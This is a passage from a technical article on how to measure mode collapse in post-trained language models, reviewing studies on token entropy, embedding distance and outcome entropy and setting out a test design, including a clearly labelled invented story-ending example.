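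The comparison between Think and Instruct is confounded, however, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model. The 38% loss in the table is therefore what remained after a second round of fine-tuning restored some of the diversity lost in the first. The second round recovered a median of 40% of the loss and increased embedding distance on 13 of the 15 tasks, so a collapsed model may be partly repairable. But the two rounds differed in data, starting point and use of reasoning, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having more teachers.

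RL-Zero's stories probably stayed varied because training hardly changed them, so its 93% doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves variety in stories either. Most of its variants were trained on maths, code or following instructions, and none got much better at writing stories. A language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, compared with 97% for Think and Instruct.

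#### Answering without reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made Think's answers alike. They inserted an empty reasoning block so that the model answered directly. They report that this did not restore diversity. For stories, the embedding distance rose only slightly, from 0.199 to 0.245.

In their own figures for summaries, however, the distance without reasoning doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 for Reddit posts and rose from 0.091 to 0.220 for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Quality fell sharply at the same time. The share of summaries that a judge preferred to the reference summary dropped from 98% to 50% for news articles and from 38% to 13% for Reddit posts. The extra distance may therefore come from summaries that failed in different ways. N-gram diversity again moved in the opposite direction, falling from 0.78 to 0.56 for Reddit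 posts.

### Entailment scores that stayed high

A measure based on entailment showed much less change. A classifier compared the sentences at matching positions in two outputs and estimated the probabilities that one entailed or contradicted the other. The diversity score is

$$D = 1 - \overline{(p_{\text{entail}} - p_{\text{contradict}})}$$

where the bar is the average over pairs of outputs. The score is near 0 if the outputs entail each other, near 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh entailments.

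For stories, the base model scored 1.16, Think 1.12 and Instruct 1.02. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the post-trained models still write logically distinct narratives. But corresponding sentences in two stories rarely entail each other even when the plots are the same, so a high score doesn't rule out that a model is repeating the same plot.

The score is more informative for shorter answers that address the same point. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fell from 1.08 for the base model to 0.70 for Think. On PRISM, which includes contested questions about values, Think scored 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, although their embedding distances were almost identical, at about 0.09. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether Think's answers express a wider range of views or are just less consistent.

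### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

When a task has a right answer, a model can lose diversity by making fewer mistakes. To separate this from a loss of variety among good answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed the embedding distance twice, once over all 16 outputs and once over only the correct ones. They estimated the loss of variety among good answers as the share of the overall drop in distance that also appeared among the correct outputs.

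The share varied widely between tasks. It was 83% for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and 57% to 64% for maths. It was 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval, which are both sets of coding problems.

On HumanEval, the distance over all programs fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in Instruct, a drop of 0.318. Among correct programs, it fell from 0.123 to 0.091, a drop of only 0.032. About nine-tenths of the apparent collapse on this task therefore came from wrong programs that Instruct no longer wrote.

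The method may underestimate the narrowing, because it uses only prompts with at least two correct outputs. For a weak base model these are mostly the easier problems, which may allow few different solutions. The Vendi score also tends to rise with the number of correct answers. On GSM8K, the base model had 1.7 effective answers among about 8.5 correct ones, and Think had 1.3 among about 15, so the true gap is probably wider.

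For code, the researchers also compared the structure of correct programs by measuring the share of syntax fragments that two programs did not have in common. Between the base model and Think, this share fell from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval and from 0.93 to 0.59 on MBPP, so correct programs became more alike, especially on MBPP.

#### What the lost variety costs

A user can sometimes improve accuracy by majority voting, which means sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had less room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra problems, RL-Zero-Math and Think without reasoning were each right about 49% of the time. Voting raised RL-Zero-Math's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were also about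 twice as far apart.

That doesn't prove varied correct answers cause the larger gain. Voting works when wrong answers differ from each other, and the distance between correct answers doesn't measure this.

Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers couldn't separate good outputs from mistakes. Some of the base model's variety may have come from failed stories, since the judge nearly always preferred the stories written by Think and Instruct.

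### Token entropy against semantic diversity

The Olmo 3 study measured everything except token entropy. Cheng and colleagues measured both token entropy and embedding distance on the outputs they used to calculate branching factors, which came from six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. This gave an average token entropy and an average embedding distance for each of 2,400 combinations of prompt and model.

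They then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts the distance from the entropy while allowing for other differences. Leaving out the terms for task, prompt, model family and output length, it is

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = 0.688\,R + F\,(1.323\,R - 0.325) + \dots$$

where $\mu$ is the expected distance and $R$ is the token entropy, measured in standard deviations above or below the average of all 2,400 values. $F$ is 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model. The logarithm keeps the predicted distance between 0 and 1.

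The coefficient on entropy is 0.688 for base models and 2.011 (0.688 + 1.323) for post-trained models. If a prompt's outputs have a distance of 0.20 and the entropy rises by one standard deviation, the expected distance would rise to 0.33 in a base model and to 0.65 in a post-trained one.

Within each group, then, token entropy is a useful proxy for output diversity. If a post-trained model's entropy on a prompt is unusually low for the task and length, its outputs are likely to be unusually similar. This counts against the strongest version of the 2023 objection, that token entropy is unrelated to variety of content.

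#### Whether the steeper slope is real

The base and post-trained models cover different ranges of entropy, with branching factors that imply averages of 1.53 and 0.48 nats per token, respectively. The steeper slope may therefore not show, as Cheng and colleagues believe it does, that post-trained models convert token entropy into semantic diversity more efficiently.

Every model might follow the same curve, with distance in meaning rising steeply up to about 1 nat of entropy and then levelling off. Most post-trained models would then be on the steep part and most base models on the flat part. A straight line fitted to each group would be steeper for post-trained models, even if post-training had no effect on how entropy translates into meaning. The regression can't distinguish this explanation from a real effect of post-training.

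#### Less diverse at the same entropy

The coefficient of −0.325 is a reason not to compare a base model with its post-trained version by token entropy alone. If both models had the average entropy and the base model's outputs had a distance of 0.30, the post-trained model's outputs would have an expected distance of about 0.24. An evaluator who looked only at entropy would wrongly conclude that the two models were equally varied.

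This gap applies only at the average entropy of all the models, about 1.0 nats per token. Because the slopes differ, the gap changes with entropy and would close about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average. Post-trained models are usually well below the average, and at their typical 0.48 nats the gap would be roughly −1.25, enough to reduce a distance of 0.30 to 0.11. Few base models have such low entropy, so this estimate depends heavily on Qwen's, the only base model with a branching factor below 3 on any task. The gap also varies with output length, because the regression fits a separate length curve to each group.

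Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures. The table gives the slope for each group and the gap at average entropy.

| Analysis | Slope, base | Slope, post-trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.688 | 2.011 | −0.325 |
| Entropy from the top 5,000 tokens | 0.562 | 2.059 | −0.181 |
| Same encoder, different instruction | 0.515 | 1.621 | −0.149 |
| Different encoder (E5-Mistral) | 0.295 | 1.356 | −0.486 |
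| Vendi score instead of distance | 0.576 | 1.615 | −1.157 |

The slopes are positive in every row and always steeper after post-training. The difference in slope is less certain, because its p-value is 0.074 when entropy is computed from the top 5,000 tokens instead of the top 100, so a difference of this size could plausibly arise by chance. The differences for distance and the Vendi score are not directly comparable, because the two measures use different scales.

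The relationship between token entropy and semantic diversity also depends on the type of text. At equal entropy and length, stories had smaller semantic distances between them than sentence completions did.

#### Comparing models or comparing prompts

For the final check, Cheng and colleagues grouped outputs by meaning instead of using embeddings. They used a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to judge which of the 24 outputs for each prompt were similar, then computed the entropy over the groups. They also split token entropy into a part that compares different models on the same prompt and a part that compares prompts by their average entropy over all six models.

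Across models given the same prompt, higher token entropy again went with more variety of meaning, with a slope of 0.659 for base models and 1.104 for post-trained ones. Across prompts, base models showed no clear relationship. For post-trained models the relationship was negative, at about −0.83, so prompts with higher token entropy tended to get less varied answers.

This contradicts the idea that a prompt with high token entropy will always have varied answers. One possible reason is that the judge was stricter for some prompts than others, which is why the researchers separated the two comparisons. The grouping method could also have distorted the result, because it merged two groups whenever the judge matched any member of one with any member of the other.

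### Which measures agree with people

Neither study tested its measures against human judgements of variety. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, tested theirs this way on 50 problems that require an unusual use of everyday objects. Three annotators compared GPT-4o with two versions of Qwen-3-32B, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. For each pair of models, they chose the model with the broader range of ideas, and the majority vote decided the result.

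The researchers then checked how often each automatic measure favoured the same model. They report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Measure | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.56 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.49 |
| Distinct words | 0.37 |
| Overlap of word sequences between outputs (Self-BLEU) | 0.35 |
| Distinct word pairs | 0.34 |

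If each model won half its comparisons, a kappa of 0.56 would mean 78% agreement, and 0.34 would mean 67%. Both measures of meaning did better than all three measures of wording. With only 50 problems, the difference between semantic entropy and cosine similarity is too small to rank them confidently. The comparison didn't include token entropy.

Semantic entropy was higher when the outputs' embeddings were less similar, as expected if both measure variety of meaning. It also rose with temperature and tended to be higher for models whose solutions another language model ranked as more novel. As Llama models increased in size from 8 to 405 billion parameters, semantic entropy was largely stable and sometimes fell.

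These results concern the variety of the next step, not of complete solutions. At each step, Tan and colleagues sampled ten possible continuations, measured their semantic entropy, and added the most likely one to the solution before moving on. They used the same procedure for stories. A model could suggest ten different next scenes every time and still end every story with a wedding. Averaging over steps can therefore miss a fixed ending, for the same reason token entropy does.

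### Entropy as a signal in reinforcement learning

Researchers who use reinforcement learning to train models to reason often monitor exploration with token entropy. The model writes several solutions to a problem, an automatic check rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. A fall in token entropy is a warning that exploration may be ending, which matters because a model that tries only one approach can't discover a better one.

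One remedy is to reward the entropy itself. With such an entropy bonus, training maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H_t\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward for a solution, $H_t$ is the token entropy at position $t$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus.

Like token entropy itself, the bonus can favor varied wording over varied strategies. Suppose a model has settled on one of two equally good strategies for a problem. Returning to an even choice between them would add 0.69 nats of entropy, while an even choice between two synonyms at 20 points in the solution would add 13.9 nats. With $\beta = 0.01$, the bonus would be 0.007 for the change in strategy and 0.139 for the synonyms. Higher token entropy during training therefore doesn't prove that the model has found new approaches. To find out, researchers would have to sort the solutions by strategy, as Yu and colleagues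 did.

Token entropy can also overstate the loss of diversity. In Yu and colleagues' GTPO runs, training eliminated far fewer strategies than the entropy curve alone would suggest.

In the Olmo 3 results, Think's n-gram diversity fell between DPO and the end of reinforcement learning, while its embedding distance rose on ten of the 15 tasks, though several of these changes were very small. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the KL penalty let the model return to kinds of answer that earlier stages had suppressed. But Instruct went through the same kind of reinforcement learning and lost diversity. On GSM8K, that stage alone lowered embedding distance by 37% of the base model's value. The results also leave out the model's reasoning, where much of the exploration would take place.

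Embedding distance can mislead during training too. One RL-Zero model, trained on code for longer than the others, solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems on a single attempt. The distance between all its programs was 0.44, slightly more than the base model's 0.41. Its incorrect programs were varied, but its correct ones were more alike than the base model's, with a distance of 0.07 compared with 0.12.

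### The case no study here demonstrates

None of these studies shows a model whose token entropy stayed level while the diversity of its whole outputs collapsed. Karouzos and colleagues found narrower content with more varied n-grams, but their comparison is incomplete because it doesn't include token entropy. Cheng and colleagues found that token entropy fell after post-training in all twelve combinations of model and task, so someone measuring only token entropy would still have noticed a loss of diversity.

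The regression comes closest to a direct test. It compares base and post-trained models at equal token entropy and usually predicts less semantic diversity for the post-trained ones. But it combines different models and prompts, and it adjusts for entropy statistically instead of comparing pairs of models with matched entropy. A direct test would follow one model through training and measure token entropy and the diversity of story endings on the same samples at each checkpoint.

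## Designing a test and reading results that disagree

A test for mode collapse should compute token entropy, outcome entropy and embedding distance on the same samples, and compare each with a reference chosen in advance. When the measures disagree, the pattern suggests a cause that a further check can confirm. The evaluator also needs to compare outputs across prompts, because average diversity within prompts can't distinguish a model that writes the same story for every prompt from one that writes a different fixed story for each.

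### The order of the test

1. State the outcome that ought to vary, such as how a story ends, and the reference for how much it should vary.
2. Choose prompts that leave this outcome open.
3. Fix the sampling settings and the length limit for every model.
4. Draw the same number of outputs per prompt from each model.
5. Mark incoherent and unfinished outputs, record their share and set them aside.
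6. Compute token entropy, outcome entropy and embedding distance on the remaining outputs.
7. Resample whole prompts to estimate the uncertainty of each result.

An evaluator who picks the outcome only after reading the samples can always find something that repeats, so this choice has to come first.

#### Prompts

Any model will write about weddings if the prompt mentions an engagement. It's safer to use openings that fit many endings, and to write them in several styles so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

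The prompts should also be new to the model, since it may answer a familiar prompt with a memorised response. Karouzos and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 post-training data for 13-word sequences from their 15 tasks. Nine tasks, including the story prompts, had an overlap of 2% or less, and the other six had 7% to 30%.

#### Sampling settings

Developers often recommend different sampling settings for different models. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. An evaluator can use identical settings to isolate the effect of training or recommended settings to show what users get, and one with enough money can do both.

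The length limit must be high enough for the model to finish its answer. If the model reasons first, the evaluator should either turn reasoning off or set the limit high enough to cover it too, and should measure only the answer.

#### Incoherent outputs

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring "effective semantic diversity", the diversity of outputs that meet a quality threshold. For a collapse test, the threshold should be low. If a judge keeps only the stories it rates highest, and it gives higher ratings to stories that end in weddings, the selection itself will make the endings look alike. Asking only whether a story is finished and makes sense avoids most of this problem.

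Removing outputs leaves the models with samples of different sizes. The evaluator can keep sampling until every prompt has the same number of usable outputs from each model, and report how many outputs that took.

### The reference and models that vary too much

A model can vary too little or too much, and only a reference shows which. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure both errors with one number. They take the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divide the model's value $C(q)$ by the value for the target population $C(p)$:

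$$R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the target's. A ratio above 1 means the model has collapsed, and at 2 it has half as many effective choices as the target. A ratio below 1 means the model is over-dispersed, with answers that vary more than they should. If a question has one right answer, the target's answers nearly always match each other, and a ratio well below 1 means the model is making mistakes.

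#### Survey answers

Skobelev and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, two Gemma models and two Qwen3.5 models. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, then asked a question from one of three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey or the American National Election Studies. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the answer letters with the answers of at least 60 real respondents from the same demographic group.

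Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to human variety, at 0.99 to 1.10. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on respondents' answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Smaller training sets could move the ratio further from 1, and Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose as high as 2.22. The improvement also held for respondents whose answers were not used in training, with final medians between 1.01 and 1.08.

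This doesn't necessarily contradict the studies in which fine-tuning on narrower data caused collapse, because the training data here came from tens of thousands of people.

#### What a ratio of 1 leaves open

A model can match the target's variety and still give the wrong answers. If 70% of people answer yes and 70% of the model's answers are no, two random answers from the same source match 58% of the time, whether the source is the people or the model, so the ratio is exactly 1. Something like this happened with Qwen3.5-2B. Before fine-tuning, the typical distance between model and human answers was at least 0.32 for every model on every survey, so at least about a third of the probability was on the wrong options. After training on all the data, the distance was between 0.06 and 0.11.

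Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model close enough to the target must have about the right variety:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The guarantee is useful for a single survey answer but rarely for a story, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token story has a divergence of 5 nats, which gives a bound of 2.2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out. At this length, the bound is informative only if the divergence is below 0.002 nats per token.

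#### Computer programs

In another experiment, the same four models wrote 32 programs for each of about 2,600 contest problems. Two programs almost never match exactly, so the researchers compared the structure of the code and used the average similarity in place of the matching probability. The reference was accepted programs written by people.

The median ratios started at 1.04 and 1.64 for the Gemma models and at 0.74 and 0.84 for the Qwen models. Fine-tuning on the human programs brought all four to between 0.92 and 1.00. A model can be too uniform on one task and too varied on another, as Qwen3.5-4B was on the surveys and the programs.

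The over-dispersion is less certain than the collapse. Before fine-tuning, only 43% of one Qwen model's programs and 13.5% of the other's were valid Python, and the researchers excluded the rest. By default, one Qwen model reasoned before answering and the other didn't, but the researchers did not record the settings the software actually used. They acknowledge that this confounds comparisons between models.

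An evaluator of stories can compute the same ratio from labelled endings by dividing the model's share of matching pairs by the reference's. With few stories per prompt, some references will have no matching pairs, so averaging the shares over prompts before dividing is more stable.

### Variety within and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, distinguish variety within a prompt from variety across prompts. For any diversity measure $D$, and $N$ prompts with a set of outputs $O_i$ for each, the two are

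$$D_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad D_{\text{across}} = D\big(\{y_1, \dots, y_N\}\big)$$

where $y_i$ is a single output for prompt $i$.

Kirk and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. Among summaries of the same post, the RLHF model had much lower n-gram diversity and embedding distance than the model with only supervised fine-tuning. Among summaries of different posts, it was only slightly less diverse. An entailment measure showed no meaningful difference in either case. Strengthening the KL penalty, which many expected to protect diversity, further reduced the variety among summaries of the same post.

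"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" describes the small drop in diversity across prompts as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike whatever the input. The test made this effect hard to detect because summaries of different posts have to differ. Story openings that leave the ending open are better for finding an attractor, an output that the model tends toward from many different prompts.

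#### Fifty prompts

With labelled outcomes the two kinds of variety are linked by an identity. If $X$ is the prompt and $S$ the outcome,

$$H(S) = H(S \mid X) + I(X; S)$$

The left side is the entropy of outcomes pooled over all prompts, and $H(S \mid X)$ is the average entropy within a prompt. The mutual information, $I(X;S)$, measures how much the outcome depends on the prompt.

Consider three imaginary models, each tested on the same 50 prompts.

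| Model | Within prompts | Pooled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed story per prompt, all different | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| A wedding party every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of 50 stories at random, whatever the prompt | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |

The first two models are completely predictable once the prompt is known, so their entropy within prompts is zero. Only their pooled entropy differs. It is $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats, for the model with 50 different stories, and zero for the model that always writes about a wedding party. A user who asks each question once would find the first model varied and the second very repetitive.

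The model that picks at random produces varied output by either measure, but its output doesn't depend on the request. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this "template collapse" in *RAGEN-2*. They report it in agents trained by reinforcement learning, whose reasoning looked varied for any one input but was much the same for all inputs. To detect it, they calculated how likely each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in a batch, and checked whether it was most likely under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, reasoning that didn't depend on the prompt would pass this check 1.6% of the time. A related measure of dependence on the prompt had a correlation of 0.39 with final task performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

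Small samples exaggerate this dependence. With 20 outputs per prompt, the within-prompt estimate for the random model averages about 2.8 nats, whereas the pooled estimate from all 1,000 outputs is close to 3.9. From this gap of 1.1 nats, an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the stories depend on the prompt. To see how large a gap arises by chance, the evaluator can shuffle the outputs between prompts and recompute it.

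#### The same split for embeddings

*Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) splits the Vendi score into two factors, one for variety that comes from the model (the conditional score) and one for variety that comes from the prompts. In one example, the image generator DALL·E 3 drew many breeds of dog and bird for similar prompts, then drew the same dog and bird in many scenes. The images with varied scenes had a higher ordinary Vendi score but a lower conditional score than the images with varied breeds.

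This method is useful for a collection with only one output per prompt, because it compares outputs from similar prompts. An evaluator who can draw 20 outputs for each prompt can instead compute a Vendi score for each prompt and average the scores.

### How certain the result is

Twenty stories for one prompt share its characters and setting, so they provide less information than twenty stories for different prompts. A bootstrap over prompts allows for this when estimating uncertainty. The evaluator randomly draws as many prompts as the original test had, with replacement, keeps all the outputs for each prompt drawn, and recomputes the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same prompts for both and resample the per-prompt differences.

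A confidence interval computed over prompts estimates how much the result would change with new prompts. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this from how much the result would change if the same prompts were run again. A claim about a model's stories in general needs the interval over prompts.

Treating related outputs as independent makes results look more certain than they are, and the size of the error varies widely. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark with 200 groups of six related comparisons, found that resampling whole groups widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for groups could more than triple the standard errors on popular benchmarks, and recommends reporting the number of groups.

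Prompts can be related too. If an evaluator makes 50 prompts by putting different names into four templates, the prompts form only four independent groups. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) handles this by resampling templates first and then items within each template. Its tests had only three or four templates, so it also reports a second interval and treats neither as final.

The bootstrap doesn't work well for the pooled entropy, because drawing prompts with replacement repeats some and omits others. For the model with 50 different fixed stories, the resampled entropy averages 3.3 nats instead of 3.9. Leaving out one prompt at a time and measuring how much the result changes avoids the repeats.

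### Four combinations of token entropy and semantic diversity

Training can affect token-level diversity and the diversity of whole outputs differently. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured both through a controlled training pipeline and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training had different effects on them. The table gives the likely cause of each combination of high and low diversity. "High" means close to or above the reference, and "low" means below it by more than the uncertainty.

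| Token entropy | Semantic diversity | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | No collapse, or incoherent text | Read a random sample and compare the shares of incoherent outputs | Counting nonsense or errors as variety |
| High | Low | Varied wording around a fixed outcome | Edit stories midway, regenerate the rest and see whether the outcome returns | Ruling out collapse because token entropy is normal |
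| Low | High | A few early choices decide the content | Plot entropy by position and look for peaks near the start | Reporting a collapse of content from the average entropy |
| Low | Low | Collapse of wording and content, or a task with one right answer | Measure the reference on the same prompts | Assuming that the lost wording caused the lost content |

Each combination can also come from a faulty measurement. Semantic diversity may appear low because the classes are too broad, or high because the encoder is responding to names.

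Outcome entropy and embedding distance can also disagree. If outcome entropy is low and embedding distance is high, the stories probably share an ending but differ elsewhere. You can check this by embedding one-sentence summaries of the endings. If outcome entropy is high and embedding distance is low, the classes may be too fine, or a shared style may be making the embeddings similar. Reading a few pairs of stories from different classes usually shows which explanation is right.

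The labelled outcome should carry the most weight if people have checked the labels, because it is the only direct measure of what the evaluator set out to test. The other two measures help explain the result and can reveal changes that the classes don't cover.

### An invented story test

The following test and all its numbers are invented. A developer wants to know whether reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, narrowed the range of endings in a model's stories. The developer has checkpoints from before and after that stage, and uses the earlier one as the reference. The evaluator also collects 20 human stories, each by a different writer, for ten of the prompts.

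#### Samples

The evaluator writes 50 story openings that don't suggest an ending and defines eight classes of ending. The checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning both run at a temperature of 1 without truncated sampling, with a limit of 1,000 tokens per story. The evaluator samples until each checkpoint has produced 20 finished, coherent stories for every prompt. This takes 1,040 attempts for the earlier checkpoint and 1,020 for the later one, so incoherent text can't explain much of any difference between them. The stories average about 500 tokens in both sets.

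For one prompt, the 20 stories from the earlier checkpoint have six endings, with counts of 6, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The outcome entropy is 1.67 nats, or 5.3 effective endings, and 16% of story pairs share an ending. Of the later checkpoint's 20 stories, 16 end in a wedding, three in a reconciliation and one in a death. The outcome entropy is 0.61 nats, or 1.8 effective endings, and 65% of pairs share an ending.

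#### Results

| Measure | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, nats per token | 1.12 | 1.10 | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.02) |
| Outcome entropy within prompts, nats | 1.70 | 0.64 | −1.06 (−1.16 to −0.96) |
| Outcome entropy pooled, nats | 1.98 | 0.83 | −1.15 (−1.22 to −1.08) |
| Matching pairs within prompts | 17% | 66% | +49 points (44 to 54) |
| Embedding distance, whole stories | 0.36 | 0.33 | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.01) |
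| Embedding distance, summaries of endings | 0.48 | 0.22 | −0.26 (−0.30 to −0.22) |

Token entropy shows no clear change, but this isn't evidence against a collapse. Losing 1.06 nats of outcome entropy over a 500-token story would lower the average by only about 0.002 nats per token, which is too small to detect with an interval 40 times as wide.

The pooled entropy shows that the same ending dominates for nearly every prompt after reinforcement learning, rather than each prompt having a different most common ending. It is only 0.83 nats, out of a maximum of 2.08 for eight classes. It exceeds the within-prompt entropy by 0.19 nats, but shuffling the stories between prompts still leaves a gap of 0.16, so the ending depends very little on the prompt.

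The two embedding distances look inconsistent until the evaluator calibrates them on a scale where 0 is the distance between paraphrases and 1 is the distance between unrelated stories. For whole stories, those raw distances are 0.15 and 0.65, and the calibrated distance falls from 0.42 to 0.36. For the summaries, they are 0.14 and 0.62, and the calibrated distance falls from 0.71 to 0.17. The stories still differ in most of what happens but end the same way.

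#### Checks and verdict

For endings, these results match high token entropy combined with low semantic diversity, but two checks could still show that this interpretation is wrong.

To check whether the labeller calls too many endings weddings, two people label 200 of the stories without seeing its answers or knowing which checkpoint wrote them. They agree with each other on 95% of the stories and with the labeller on 93%, and its errors aren't skewed towards weddings.

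The weddings might also follow from earlier events that the later checkpoint writes more often. To test this, the evaluator takes 20 of the later checkpoint's wedding stories, replaces a sentence halfway through each with one that makes a wedding unlikely, and has both checkpoints continue from the new sentence. The later checkpoint still reaches a wedding in 58% of continuations, and the earlier one in 4%. The later checkpoint therefore tends to write weddings even when the plot makes them unlikely.

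On the ten prompts with human stories, 15% of the human pairs match, compared with 17% of pairs from the earlier checkpoint and 65% from the later one. These rates are 1.1 and 4.3 times the human rate, so the earlier checkpoint is about as varied as people and the later one is much less varied.

Reinforcement learning collapsed the stories' endings onto weddings without measurably reducing the variety of their wording. This conclusion applies to stories of about 500 tokens that begin like these 50 openings. The test can't show which part of the reward caused the change.

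### What to report, and a cheaper version

For someone else to repeat the test, the evaluator should publish:

- the exact version of each model, the full text of the prompts and any chat template
- the temperature, top-p, top-k and length limit, and whether the model reasoned before answering
- the numbers of prompts, templates and outputs, and the rule and share for excluded outputs
- the outcome classes, the labeller's instructions and its agreement with people
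- the encoder, its input limit and the texts used to calibrate it
- the reference, the unit of entropy, the averaging method and the way of computing intervals

Software defaults can change between versions without the evaluator noticing, so it's safest to set every option explicitly and save the settings that the software reports. Publishing the outputs lets others apply new classes or a new encoder without sampling again.

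A simpler version of the test can drop the embeddings, the edited stories and the automatic labeller. The evaluator draws ten stories for each of 20 prompts from the model and from the reference, mixes all 400, and reads only the endings, without knowing which model wrote them. The evaluator then calculates, for each model, the share of same-prompt pairs whose endings match. If both models behaved as in the invented test, and the prompts were all alike, the difference between the two shares would be about ten times its standard error. Detecting a small loss of variety would need a larger sample.

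It also works on hosted models that return no probabilities. Pooling the same labels shows whether one ending dominates across prompts. The reference and the range of prompts are worth keeping, since 400 stories from one prompt would only show how the model handles that prompt.
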